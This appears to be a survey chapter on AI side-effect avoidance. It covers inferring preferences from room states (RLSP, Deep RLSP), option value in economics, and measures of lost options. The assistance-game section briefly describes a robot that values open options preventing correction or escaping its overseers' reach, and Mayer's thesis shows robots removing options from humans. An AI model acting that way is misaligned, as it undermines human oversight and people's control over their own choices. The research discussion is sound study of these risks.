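| Test | Stated reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
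|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the robot's path | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Moving toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Collecting apples | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | succeeds | succeeds if the penalty is small | succeeds if the penalty is small | succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

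In the room with the vase, RLSP gave broken vases a negative weight, as intended. It also gave carpets a small positive weight, because Alice's likely routes to the door usually crossed one. The error did no harm here, but it shows how easily the method can infer a preference from a coincidence.

The toy train moves round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. RLSP gave a negative weight to broken trains and no weight to the train's position, since a preference for one position would not help to explain the state of the room. The robot walked round the train and let it run. When the robot was instead penalized for any change, it broke the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is.

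The apple test has three trees and a basket. Alice gives no instructions, so the stated reward is zero everywhere. The basket was empty when she started and holds two apples when the robot arrives. RLSP inferred that she wants apples in the basket and not on the trees, and the robot picked more apples. A penalty could not produce this behaviour, because it only gives a robot reasons to refrain. It is less clear whether the behaviour is desirable. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice set.

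The battery test described earlier is the hard version, because its stated reward covers only reaching the door. In the easy version, the stated reward also covers the running train, so a robot that simply follows instructions does well, and the penalties do no harm if they are small enough.

RLSP's one failure was the distant vase, for which the likelihood ratio was close to 1. An agent that combined RLSP with a small penalty on permanent losses would presumably have avoided breaking it.

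These results show that the inference can work, but not how often it would work in a home. The researchers designed each room to illustrate one property, wrote the features by hand and gave the robot a correct model of the world.

### When the robot does not know the history

A robot entering a house will seldom know where the owner was earlier. Shah and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with every starting state equally likely. The robot behaved well in all the rooms, including the one with the distant vase, where it had failed before. Alice might now have started at the purple door, and her shortest way from there to the black door would have led through the vase, so the intact vase was evidence that she did not want it broken.

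The inferred weights also changed. The negative weight on broken vases shrank because in many of the additional histories Alice had no chance to break one. The mistaken preference for carpets disappeared because RLSP no longer relied on the few routes consistent with a known starting point. In the apple test, the basket might already have held one or two apples at the start, so RLSP inferred a weaker wish to collect them. In the battery test, RLSP wrongly inferred that Alice did not much mind the train running low, but the robot still delivered the battery.

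The robot also has to assume a value for T, the length of time Alice has been acting. If the assumed time is too short, RLSP learns little, because one or two actions could serve many purposes. If it is too long, the robot still learns what not to do, because a vase that seems to have survived for 100 steps looks even more precious than it is. But the robot would also infer that Alice cared little about apples if she collected only two in 100 steps. The battery room becomes very hard to explain, because Alice would have had to wait until the 98th step before putting the battery in. Even then, the robot performed no worse than it would have with the stated reward alone.

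Lost time is therefore a smaller risk for prohibitions than for tasks, at least in these rooms. The risk is greater in a house, because its owners make plans that last for months and the robot may see only the middle of a plan.

The mathematics of RLSP makes this problem worse by assuming that Alice's efforts end when the robot arrives, so that the room is her finished work. In Shah's example, a robot arrives the day before Alice moves house, finds her living room full of boxes, and infers that she likes having boxes there. The robot is right that she wanted the boxes there, because putting them there took effort, but it mistakes a step in her plan for the goal. Shah has said that a version without a fixed end would be better, and that the team noticed the problem only when the work was nearly done.

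### Deep RLSP

Most interesting environments have far too many states to list. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaces the sum over all histories with a sample, drawn by running the simulation backwards from the observed state.

Deep RLSP uses two neural networks. Given a state, one predicts which action the person has just taken, and the other predicts the state before that action. The algorithm alternates between them to step back from the present to a plausible past. It then simulates forwards from there, with a simulated person acting on the current estimate of the reward. Finally, it raises the weight of features that were more common in the backward simulation than in the forward one, and lowers the weight of the others.

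If the algorithm currently guesses that the user wants the vase broken, the simulated user breaks it in the forward simulation. The backward simulation starts from a whole vase, which must have been whole at every earlier step too. Because the two simulations differ, the algorithm lowers its estimate of how much the user wants the vase broken. It stops adjusting the estimate when the simulations agree.

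Deep RLSP also learns its own features. It trains a network to compress states into a short list of numbers and reconstruct the states from that list, and then finds a reward weight for each number. Letting a network learn the entire reward from one state would not work, because the easiest solution is a reward of 1 for exactly the observed state and 0 for everything else, which would make a robot try to keep the world in that exact state.

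The researchers tested this in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, on a pendulum that has to stay upright, a two-legged cheetah that runs forwards or backwards, and a one-legged hopper. They trained an expert on the true reward, then gave Deep RLSP between 1 and 50 states from the expert's runs, including the speeds of the joints but no actions. They compared it with a simple method that rewards states whose features resemble the average of the examples and does not simulate the past, and with GAIL, an established imitation method that also received the expert's actions. The figures are average scores over three runs.

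| Task | Expert | Deep RLSP, 1 state | Deep RLSP, 10 states | Averaging, 1 state | Averaging, 10 states | GAIL, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 335 | 6 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,917 | 6,466 | 6,245 | −296 |
| Cheetah backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 7,917 | 12,443 | 12,829 | −283 |
| Hopper | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,998 | 2,537 | 3,103 | 784 |

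Given ten states, Deep RLSP reached 52 per cent of the expert's score for running forwards and 59 per cent for running backwards. With the hopper, it reached 89 per cent, but only in a version that deducts points for falling. In the usual version, where a fall ends the run, the hopper scored 47 out of a possible 3,274 or so because it hopped and then fell, while GAIL scored higher by standing still.

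Surprisingly, averaging beat the full algorithm by a wide margin at running backwards. One snapshot of a running cheetah, including its speeds, shows nearly everything about the task, so working out how the cheetah got there adds little. But averaging failed almost completely on the pendulum.

Averaging also failed in several of Alice's rooms when Lindner and colleagues tested Deep RLSP there. Using the hand-written features, Deep RLSP behaved as the original algorithm had in every room. Averaging inferred that batteries should not be used up, since the room contains an unused one. Simulating the past is supposed to prevent this error by taking into account that Alice used the other battery to keep the train running. Averaging also broke the vase, but only because the feature counted broken vases, so its value was zero and averaging ignored it. Counting whole vases instead would probably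 have fixed this.

Simulating the past also helped with two unusual skills, while averaging produced nothing like either. From a single state, Deep RLSP learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg, though it sometimes fell. It needed about 50 states to match a jumping gait closely, perhaps because a single mid-air state doesn't show what kind of jump the cheetah is making.

The main practical obstacle is that errors build up as the simulation goes further back. The researchers used at most ten steps, and results got worse when they tried up to 30. The calculation at the start of this section gives only 2.6 to 1 in favour of "careful" after ten steps, and most of the evidence an old vase provides comes from much further back. Training data was also a problem. Random actions let the pendulum fall so quickly that the network never learned what a balanced one looks like, so the researchers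 had to add recordings of an expert.

### What the inferred reward is for

Shah's aim is to prevent some bad outcomes and learn more about what people want without asking more of them. Shah sees the method as one possible source of common sense for AI systems that follow human norms, but does not offer it as protection against catastrophe. Shah also says the goal is not to use the inferred preferences as a utility function, meaning a complete account of what people want, which a powerful AI system would maximise. One reason is that a system without a good model of human mistakes cannot do better than the people it learns from, so it would mostly leave the world as it is.

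An experiment with Deep RLSP supports this restraint, because the rewards it inferred gave good behaviour only when optimised lightly. Lindner and colleagues took the rewards inferred from the balancing and jumping skills and trained new policies to optimise them heavily. These policies were significantly worse than those the algorithm had learned while inferring the rewards. The cheetah meant to balance tended to fall over or do forward flips.

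Even a perfect inference would recover what people did, which is not always what they would have liked. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A robot that keeps the room messy has mistaken his lack of time for a preference. Irreversibility helps a little, because even a busy person has time to leave a vase unbroken. But something that takes a lot of work to preserve, such as an old roof, may decay even though everyone in the house wants to keep it.

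Both algorithms also assume that one person produced the observed state. In a house shared by four people, the state depends on their different wishes and on what each puts up with from the others. The cushions may be half tidy because two people tidy and two don't, and a single "Alice" who half cares about cushions describes none of them well. An intact vase is somewhat easier to interpret. Any one of the four could have broken it, so its survival shows that they all held back or that somebody stopped those who would not. It does not show that all four like the vase, because three of them may have left it alone out of fear of the fourth.

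### How state evidence compares with other evidence

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a single framework for the many kinds of human behaviour from which robots can learn preferences. It treats each behaviour as a choice from a set of options, and assumes that a person is more likely to choose an option the higher its reward. For example, a person who compares two of the robot's plans is choosing between them, and a person who switches the robot off has chosen that over letting it carry on. The framework also covers demonstrations, physical corrections, spoken instructions and even badly written reward functions.

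For the state of a room, the options are all the other states the room could have been in. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. The carpet is pristine, so people must have avoided walking on it, and the robot should too. The robot learned nothing from the carpet in Alice's room because walking on that carpet left no footprints. A step on this one leaves a lasting mark, much as a collision with a vase does.

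The framework does not reproduce RLSP exactly. RLSP adds up the probabilities of all the histories behind a state, while Jeon and colleagues average the rewards of those histories and compute a probability from the average. Suppose one history leads to the observed room with a reward of 10 and nine others lead there with a reward of 0. In RLSP, the history with a reward of 10 contributes most of the probability, because a noisily rational person would almost certainly have chosen it of the ten. The average reward is only 1, which makes the room look like a poor choice. RLSP's version seems closer to how people act, since they don't pick a state and then reach it by a random route.

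Putting all the evidence in one form lets the robot combine it. If two signals are independent once the person's preferences are fixed, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose an intact vase favours "careful" by 6.7 to 1, and Alice then pushes the robot away from the vase, which favours "careful" by 5 to 1. Together they favour "careful" by about 34 to 1. The evidence from the vase requires no effort from Alice and is available before the robot has done anything, so it is a useful starting point for deciding what to ask her. However, Shah expects that a system would learn more from recordings of many people's behaviour over a year than from inferring a year of behaviour from its results, and that small errors in the features or the model of the world would harm RLSP more than they would harm learning from recordings.

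People seem to make this kind of inference too. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger showed 40 people drawings of rooms with a pile of cookie crumbs on the floor. They asked which door the person who dropped the crumbs had used and which corner that person had been heading for. Like RLSP, their model adds up the possible paths, assuming that people walk efficiently. Its predictions correlated with the answers at 0.94, compared with 0.49 for a model that used only simple cues, such as the distance from the crumbs to each corner. When another 40 people judged from two piles of crumbs whether one person or two had been in the room, the correlation with the researchers' model fell to 0.76. Judging how many people produced a scene may be hard for humans as well as for algorithms.

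People also draw inferences from missing traces. Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2021), in *What happened here?*, found that children consider how hard a trace would be to conceal when they interpret its absence. Lopez-Brau and colleagues illustrate the idea with upturned cups. Somebody who lifts a cup full of rice will probably leave a few grains on the table, but somebody who lifts a cup covering a few large stones may leave nothing. A clean table is therefore good evidence that nobody touched the rice, but poor evidence that nobody touched the stones. By the same reasoning, a robot should learn more from an intact fragile vase than from an intact sturdy one. These studies suggest that people would find a robot's inferences natural, but they do not show that the inferences are correct, since the participants knew in advance that each visitor had a single goal and walked straight to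 it.

### Language models and household shelves

Recent systems use language models to supply the everyday knowledge that RLSP's designers had to write by hand. Most of this work concerns where people like to keep things. For *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) asked 72 people to arrange household objects in drawings of pantries, fridges and similar places, six times each. Their system, ContextSortLM, uses GPT-4 to summarise a person's preferences from their earlier arrangements, allowing several acceptable places for the same object. It then puts new objects into a half-filled space.

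ContextSortLM chose the person's own placement 59 per cent of the time. A model that saw only the current arrangement did so 37 per cent of the time in familiar settings and 31 per cent in new ones. This fits the calculation about the cushion, in which we learn much more from repeated looks at something people move back and forth than the little we learn from a single look. However, the weaker model was also not a language model, which may explain part of the gap. Another language-model system, which saw one randomly chosen earlier arrangement and ignored the current one, reached 44 per cent.

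The results also show that such preferences are loose. People often put the same object in different places on different occasions, and the 108 raters who judged the systems tolerated most reasonable variations. But ContextSortLM could treat an accident as a preference, for instance when somebody had once left a coffee mug in the fridge. The owner can move a misplaced mug, but the same kind of mistake would do more harm if it led to a permanent change.

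*OMAR* (Kreis, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that places new objects on a shelf without using earlier arrangements. The robot photographs the shelf from several angles and lists each object's contents, packaging and orientation, and whether it is edible. A language model then infers how the shelf seems to be organised and where a new object belongs. On simulated shelves with several rows of objects, the robot's placements scored 63 per cent for similarity to neighbouring objects, compared with 53 per cent for a robot that considered only where the object would fit. Both robots completed the task 95 per cent of the time.

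A program had filled these simulated shelves at random, with a bias towards grouping similar objects, so the arrangements did not reflect any person's preferences. The score therefore measures how well the robot continues a pattern. On a real shelf, the pattern might come from a person's preference, the order in which the shopping arrived, or the height of the shelves. Kreis and colleagues' robot cannot tell these apart because it does not account for how the objects got there.

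*Implicit Intelligence* (2026) tests software agents for the same kind of understanding by measuring whether they meet requirements that users expect but never state. For example, when a user at a medical appointment asks for "Do Not Disturb", a good agent considers whether emergency contacts should still get through. Unlike the clue in Alice's room, which is what she has avoided doing, the clue here is the user's present situation.

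The shelf experiments involve nothing that anyone could permanently lose. To extend them to Alice's vase, a language model would need the information that vases break easily and do not mend, which appears many times in such models' training text. It would also need information about how long this vase has stood there and who has been walking past it, which a photograph of the room does not show.

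## Valuing open options while preferences are uncertain

A robot that has just entered a house may not know how long the vase has stood there or who walks past it. It then has no evidence either way about whether anyone cares about the vase. In the 1970s, economists studied a similar problem, in which a planner must decide what to do with wild land without knowing how much people will value it. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) showed that the prospect of learning more is a reason to put off an irreversible choice. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

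### Building on a valley

Suppose a planner can build on a wild valley now or decide later. Building now brings a gain of 2. Afterwards, the buildings bring a further gain of 10 if people turn out not to care about the valley, or a loss of 12 if they do. The planner considers these two outcomes equally likely. Nobody can make a built-up valley wild again, and leaving it alone counts as 0.

Building now is worth

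2 + (½ × 10) − (½ × 12) = 1

The planner could instead wait, find out what people want, and build only if they don't mind. This gives up the immediate gain of 2, but half the time building then brings 10, and otherwise the planner gets nothing, so waiting is worth 5 on average. If the planner waits and learns nothing, building later is a gamble worth −1, so the planner leaves the valley alone and gets 0, which is less than building at once would have brought.

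All the value of waiting therefore comes from learning. In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) define option value as the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it, which here is 5 − 0 = 5. Economists also call this quasi-option value, to distinguish it from an older idea of option value that depends on people's dislike of risk. The planner in this example doesn't mind risk and just adds up expected gains.

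Option value defined in this way can never be negative. A planner who learns before choosing can take the best course in each case, while one who learns nothing must take the same course in every case. Even the best single course can't give a higher average result than choosing the best course case by case.

A large enough immediate gain still justifies building now. If the immediate gain is b, building now is worth b − 1, which exceeds the 5 from waiting once b is more than 6. A planner who ignored the coming information would compare b − 1 with 0 and build whenever b exceeded 1. The gap between the two thresholds is the option value, 5, so a tax of 5 on building now would lead this planner to the right decision. Arrow and Fisher accepted that an irreversible action may be right. They argued only that irreversibility reduces its benefits, which the planner should then weigh against the costs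 as usual.

*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) gives a rule for cases like this, which is to build now only if the immediate gain exceeds the probability of the bad outcome times the size of the loss. In the valley, that threshold is ½ × 12 = 6. The rule leaves out the possible later gain of 10 because a planner who waits can collect it too. Similarly, if a robot is unsure about a vase and can break it just as easily later, the later advantages of having it out of the way are no reason to break it today.

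Option value differs from what a survey of people's wishes is worth to the planner. Without a survey, the planner would build now and get 1, so a perfect survey is worth only 4. The option value is higher because it compares two planners who both wait, even though waiting is a mistake for the one who learns nothing. Writers on investment often use a third measure, from Dixit and Pindyck. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that it captures the net value of preservation for somebody who will learn. In the valley this is 5 − 1 = 4.

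Fisher and Hanemann's 1989 paper applies the theory to a partly hypothetical case. Botanists found a wild relative of maize in a remote part of the Mexican state of Jalisco. It grows back every year, and breeders might use it to develop a cheaper crop. Fisher and Hanemann assumed a 25 per cent chance that preserving the land would bring any such benefit and a 90 per cent chance that developing it would bring some benefit. The expected future benefits of development were about four times those of preservation ($3.111 billion against $0.763 billion), but the option value was still $0.328 billion. The planner should develop the land at once only if the current benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than this amount.

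### Kreps on the taste for larger menus

The planner wants to keep the choice open because people's wishes are uncertain. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, instead started with a preference for open options and asked what it implies about the person who has it. In Kreps's setup, a person chooses between menus and later picks one item from the chosen menu.

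Someone who knows their future tastes values a menu as highly as the best item on it, so adding an inferior item makes no difference. But someone who is unsure may prefer a combined menu to either of its parts. In the valley example, a menu with only "build" is worth −1 in the later period and a menu with only "leave wild" is worth 0, but a menu with both is worth 5.

Kreps assumed that a person likes a menu at least as much as any smaller menu made from its items. There is also a consistency condition: if adding some items to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first one brings no benefit either. Kreps proved that the choices of anyone who meets these conditions fit a formula of this kind:

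value of a menu = the sum, over possible future tastes, of the utility of its best item under each taste

Such a person chooses as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. The theorem does not show that they consciously think this way. It also does not apply to people who prefer fewer options, such as smokers who throw their cigarettes away.

Suppose Alice keeps a spare room empty. A robot could infer that she thinks she may need it, but not what for, or how likely she thinks that is. In *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, Sadowski (2009) points out that representations like Kreps's cannot separate a person's tastes from their beliefs about which taste they will have. An even chance of a use worth 10 and a 5 per cent chance of a use worth 100 both add 5 to the value of the room. Sadowski separates tastes from beliefs by observing how new information changes the person's choices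 between menus. If Alice becomes keener to keep the room after hearing that her mother may move in, the robot learns something about what she expects.

Ahn and Sarver, in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, add a record of what people later pick from their menus. If people anticipate their future choices correctly, their choices of menus and their later choices from them together identify how likely and how strong each possible taste is. Ahn and Sarver also describe people who overlook a taste they later have. A robot that relies on Alice to say which options she wants to keep could therefore miss one she will want later, since she may give away her tent in March and want to go camping in July.

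### An AI agent that will learn its goal later

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) puts an AI agent in the planner's position. It starts from the assistance game, a model in which a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows. In the usual version, as in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the two take turns acting in the same environment, and the robot updates its beliefs after each human action.

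In Turner and colleagues' version, the delayed specification assistance game, the robot learns nothing about the reward function until a random step t, when the person tells it the whole function. Until then, the robot has only a probability distribution over the reward functions the person might have. Turner and colleagues compare the robot to a taxi driver who has no passenger yet and waits within easy reach of many likely passengers, and to an empty restaurant that prepares for a range of orders.

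Their Theorem 2.7 divides the robot's expected total reward into two parts. If the correction comes at step t, the total is

(expected reward before step t) + γ^t × (average attainable utility at step t)

The proof splits the reward at the moment of correction, when the robot learns its goal. During the first part, the robot does not yet know its goal, so it can only be guided by the average of all the possible reward functions. Once it knows its goal, it should pursue it optimally. The second part is therefore an average of the best results the robot could get under each possible goal, like the value of 5 in the valley. This average is called average attainable utility.

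An invented example shows how the two parts trade off. Suppose a robot gains 2 points before the correction by walking through a vase. After the correction, Alice will ask it either to arrange flowers in the vase or to sweep the floor, with equal probability. Sweeping earns 20 whether or not the vase is whole, while arranging flowers earns 20 with a whole vase and nothing with a broken one. The average attainable utility is therefore 20 if the vase is whole and 10 if it is broken. With a discount factor of 0.9, the lost 10 points count as 5.9 if the correction comes at step 5, so the robot should walk around the vase. They count as only 1.2 if the correction comes at step 20, and the robot should break the vase whenever the correction comes at step 16 or later.

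This result is uncomfortable because the vase is permanently broken in both cases. A robot that discounts the future and expects a late correction has little reason to be careful. Turner and colleagues note that, as the expected time until correction goes to infinity, the robot can do no better than maximise the average reward. At the other extreme, if the robot does not discount and the task never ends, only what it can do after the correction matters.

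The theorem favours caution in the special case where the robot knows so little that every state looks equally good on average. Its best policy is then to maximise average attainable utility, discounted for the delay. In another special case, average attainable utility is the same in every state, so the robot gains nothing from caution and should follow its best guess about the reward.

Turner and colleagues also consider a person who has the same probability p of correcting the robot at every step. The robot can then treat the problem as an ordinary Markov decision process with the reward

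(1 − p) × average reward + p × average attainable utility

and with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. This makes the calculation much easier, because no efficient method is known for solving games with hidden information in general. The future tasks method, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed, is approximately a special case of this result.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. The robot can see the whole state of the environment and knows the probability of each possible reward function. The person only communicates, and does so completely and correctly. The timing of the correction does not depend on the robot's actions.

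The assumption about timing is the most worrying for safety. A robot that keeps its own options open may do so at the expense of the people around it. Turner and colleagues warn that it might prevent them from correcting it or move out of their reach. Neither can happen in the model, because the correction always arrives. The planner in the valley also learns what people want, whatever happens to the land. A real robot that values open options would need some other reason not to interfere with its off-switch.

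### The gridworld tests

Turner and colleagues tested whether an agent with a penalty for side effects does well when it learns its true goal late. They used two small gridworlds: the box-pushing test described earlier, and one where the agent can bump into a pacing person on its way to a target. They compared an agent that followed only the visible reward with one that also lost reward when an action changed how well it could do on a set of random goals. After ten of 20 steps, they replaced the visible goal with a different one. The score combined what the agent had earned so far on the new goal with the highest reward possible from the state it had reached.

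| Goal revealed at step 10 | Box | Pacing person |
|---|---|---|
| Random goals: share on which the penalised agent did better | 78% | 49% |
| Random goals: average advantage | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Reach the target without the side effect: advantage | 472 | 495 |
| The exact opposite of that goal: advantage | −2 | −20 |

The last two rows illustrate the argument for caution. The penalised agent did far better when the designer wanted no side effect, and lost very little when the designer wanted the reverse. This is because an agent that has left the box free can still push it into the corner, while one that has already pushed it there can't get it out.

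The results for random goals are weaker. In the gridworld with the pacing person, the penalised agent did no better than chance, and Turner and colleagues do not know why. Perhaps a collision leaves the agent nearly as free to move as before, while a box in a corner rules out every arrangement with the box somewhere else. The test also favoured the agent, because the researchers drew the penalty's goals and the test's random goals from the same distribution. People's real goals are not random, so good scores on random goals only partly show that an agent would suit people.

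### What if the learning never comes?

Waiting helps only if somebody can learn something and then use it. The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists the opportunity to gather new information as a third condition, besides uncertainty and irreversibility. Without that opportunity, the value of waiting in the valley falls from 5 to 0. It also falls to 0 if the planner learns what people want only after losing the power to build.

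Most real information is imperfect but not useless. Suppose the planner can get a survey that gives the right answer with probability a, whichever way people feel. If the survey indicates that building is harmless, which happens half the time, building is worth 10a − 12(1 − a). Waiting for a survey that is right 80 per cent of the time is therefore worth 2.8, which is still better than building now. If the survey is right only 60 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 0.6, and the planner should build now. The break-even accuracy is about 64 per cent.

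Whether an AI agent should wait for guidance likewise depends on the people it might ask. If Alice will answer a message within minutes, waiting causes little delay and her answer is probably reliable. If she has never thought about the object and will say whatever comes to mind, her answer may not be very useful. If nobody reads the agent's messages, it gains nothing by waiting.

The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes that delay often reduces the total benefit gradually and sometimes means missing an important chance to act. In the valley, if the planner has only a probability w of still being able to build after waiting, then waiting is worth 5w. Waiting is still better unless the probability of losing the chance to build is more than 80 per cent. If the difference in value between learning first and building at once were smaller, a much lower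 risk of losing that chance would justify building at once.

Fisher and Hanemann note in their 1985 paper that somebody usually has to spend resources to get information, and that the planner should not spend more on it than it is worth, which is 4 in the valley. Their distinction between independent learning, which does not require any development, and dependent learning, which does, matters more for the argument. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off the California coast to find out whether there is enough oil. When only development can provide the information, the case for some development becomes stronger.

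Fisher and Hanemann think independent learning is more common in decisions about nature. Botanists can study a plant's medicinal properties without destroying its habitat, and destroying the habitat would not teach them about those properties. The amount of development needed for learning matters a lot, because a few test wells may reveal as much as developing a whole oil field. For a household robot, asking Alice about her vase is independent learning. If she isn't sure how she would feel about an empty shelf, the robot could put the vase in a cupboard for a week, which is a kind of dependent learning that she can reverse.

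### When waiting also closes options

The valley example assumes that doing nothing preserves the valley, but doing nothing often fails to preserve options. Suppose Alice goes away for a month and the robot does not know whether she cares about a houseplant that needs water. If the robot treats doing nothing as the cautious choice and waits for her to return, the plant dies and she loses the option of keeping it. Watering the plant keeps both options open, because Alice can still throw it away.

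The OECD's guidance notes that a policy's costs, like its benefits, can be irreversible. For example, equipment built for one purpose, such as a fishing fleet, is hard to convert to another. If preserving the valley for a year meant building a flood barrier that would be useless afterwards, the planner could not recover the money, whatever they learned. Waiting would still be the better choice as long as the barrier cost less than 4.

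Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because nobody can go back in time. A planner who waits loses the first-period gain of 2 for good. The planner therefore has to compare the size of the permanent loss from each choice, rather than treat only building as irreversible. The example does this by counting the lost gain.

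In some cases every choice destroys something that people may care about. If a pipe is leaking behind an old painted wall in Alice's house, a robot can break the wall to reach the pipe or let the water ruin the floor. Counting the options each choice leaves open does not help much, since both choices remove some. The robot needs at least a rough idea of whether Alice would rather lose the painting or the floor.

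### When better information favours using more now

Intuitively, an agent that expects better information should keep more options open. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that this holds when an irreversible decision is all or nothing. More information can help an agent only if it has not yet committed itself. So if waiting is already the better choice with poor information, it remains so with good information.

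The same result holds in Epstein's example of a planner who can pave any fraction of the farmland. The better the information will be before the next decision, the less land the planner paves now. But Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) found that some conclusions about option value need to change when development can be partial. Epstein also found cases where better information leads to less flexibility.

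One of Epstein's cases concerns saving. A person has £100 to spend over three periods, and spending is irreversible. As a simple illustration, suppose money saved in the first period keeps its value, and money saved in the second either quadruples or shrinks to a quarter, with equal odds. The person may or may not learn which before deciding how much to save in the second period.

Saving more at first keeps more options open, and a person who doesn't much mind uneven spending does save more when expecting the information. In one version of Epstein's formula, this person's first-period savings rise from £71.9 to £73.8. But a person who strongly prefers even spending saves less, £70.3 instead of £71.1, because the information will help them use the remaining money well, so they need to hold less back.

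Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) replied in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that such exceptions are rare. They accept Epstein's result about saving but consider it a special case, because it requires a strong preference for spreading benefits evenly over time. Epstein's formula uses a single number for both this preference and risk aversion. When they separated the two in simulations, they found that the exception arose from the preference for even benefits. Their companion paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, reports that better information favours flexibility whenever information is worth more to an agent with more flexibility.

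Their second disagreement is about which choice is more flexible. Epstein describes a firm that has to order machines before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers later. Better information sometimes leads the firm to order more machines and sometimes fewer, which looks like an exception to the rule that better information favours flexibility. Narain and colleagues measure flexibility by the range of output the firm can still produce. If workers can easily replace machines, the firm has a wider range with few machines, because it can hire more workers when the price is high. If they can't, it has a wider range with many machines. By this measure, better information leads the firm towards flexibility in both cases.

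These exceptions don't affect a robot deciding whether to break a vase, since the robot can't break half of it. They could matter for things an agent uses gradually, such as a budget or a supply of batteries. The example of the firm also shows that an agent may need to do something substantial, such as buying machines, to keep its options open.

### Robots that help people with changing goals

In the valley and in Turner and colleagues' game, the planner or robot eventually learns what people want, and their wishes then stay the same. Mayer's MIT thesis, *Irreversible Actions in Assistance Games with a Dynamic Goal* (2024), studied robots whose human partners' goals change. Mayer chose this model partly because a robot that expects preferences to change may be more averse to irreversible actions. The games had only two or four positions, and the robot could permanently remove routes between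 them. Mayer varied how often the goal changed and how well the human acted.

The results contradicted the expectation. When the human acted at random or only approximately optimally, the robot took more irreversible actions the more often the goal moved. It rarely took any when the human acted optimally.

Moving goals may have their effect because what a robot learns about a goal is soon out of date. Suppose a perfect survey reveals what people in the valley want, but their wishes may reverse before the buildings have any effect. A 20 per cent chance of reversal reduces the value of waiting as much as if the survey were right only 80 per cent of the time. If the chance of reversal is above about 36 per cent, the planner should build now.

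The quality of the human's choices may matter for a different reason. Closing a route can hardly help an optimal human, who makes good use of every open one. But a human who acts at random may take a route that leads away from the goal, and a robot can prevent this by closing it. If this explanation is right, it is worrying, because real people are only approximately optimal. A robot that shares their goals could still decide to take options away from them for their own good.

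These games show that changing preferences do not automatically make a robot more careful, and that the value of an open option depends on who will use it. They have too few positions to show how a household robot would behave.

### The odds have to come from somewhere

The planner starts with even odds that people value the valley, and would reason the same way whether everybody loved it or nobody had heard of it. The argument for open options is therefore not evidence that people value the valley. To see how evidence about their wishes would change the decision, let q be the probability that they value the valley, and keep the gains and losses as before.

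| q | Build now | Wait without learning | Wait and learn | Option value | Best choice if the planner can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 0 | Build now |
| 0.1 | 9.8 | 7.8 | 9 | 1.2 | Build now |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | Wait |
| 0.9 | −7.8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Wait |
| 1 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Leave it wild |

Option value is highest when the planner is most unsure what to do, and disappears when the planner knows what people want. At even odds, the planner leaves the valley alone in the first period only because it expects to learn something. When q is 0.9, the planner would leave the valley alone even without a chance to learn, because people very probably value it.

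Evidence from the past can supply these odds. If the people nearby have had many chances to build on the valley and have always chosen not to, the planner should raise q. If they lacked the money or tools to build, q should stay near its starting value, and the planner depends much more on the chance to learn.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution over possible goals is hard to specify. Treating all goals as equally likely avoids having to guess what people want, but an agent that does this would give the widow's bath water no special protection.

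## Measuring how many options an action removes

An agent needs a number for how many options an action removes so that it can weigh that loss against its task. The earliest proposal measures only whether the agent can still get back to where it started. Later measures cover every state the agent could reach, or how well it could do on other goals, and include the simpler measures as special cases.

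### Staying able to return

Moldovan and Abbeel's rule for safe exploration is a constraint, not a penalty:

probability of getting home when recalled ≥ δ

The agent needs a single return plan whose chance of working, averaged over all the versions of the world it considers possible, is at least δ, a level set by the user. Suppose the way home is to the left in half of these versions and to the right in the other half, and a wrong turn can't be undone. A way home exists in every version, but the agent doesn't know which way to turn, so it must not set out if δ is above 0.5.

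Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a Mars rover that could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only 5 degrees. Without the constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. With δ = 0.98, it reduced its uncertainty about the terrain more than twice as much as the unconstrained rover, and with δ = 0.70, eleven times as much. With δ = 1, it could not explore safely at all. Staying mobile helped the rover with its own task, but a household robot has no such reason to spare a vase, because breaking the vase doesn't stop it from reaching the door.

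Krakovna and colleagues describe a penalty based on the same idea. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

reach(x, y) = the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy achieves

where N is the number of steps from x to y. The result is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. With γ = 1, the formula gives the highest probability of ever arriving. The penalty compares the agent's present state s with a baseline state b, such as the starting state:

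unreachability = 1 − reach(s, b)

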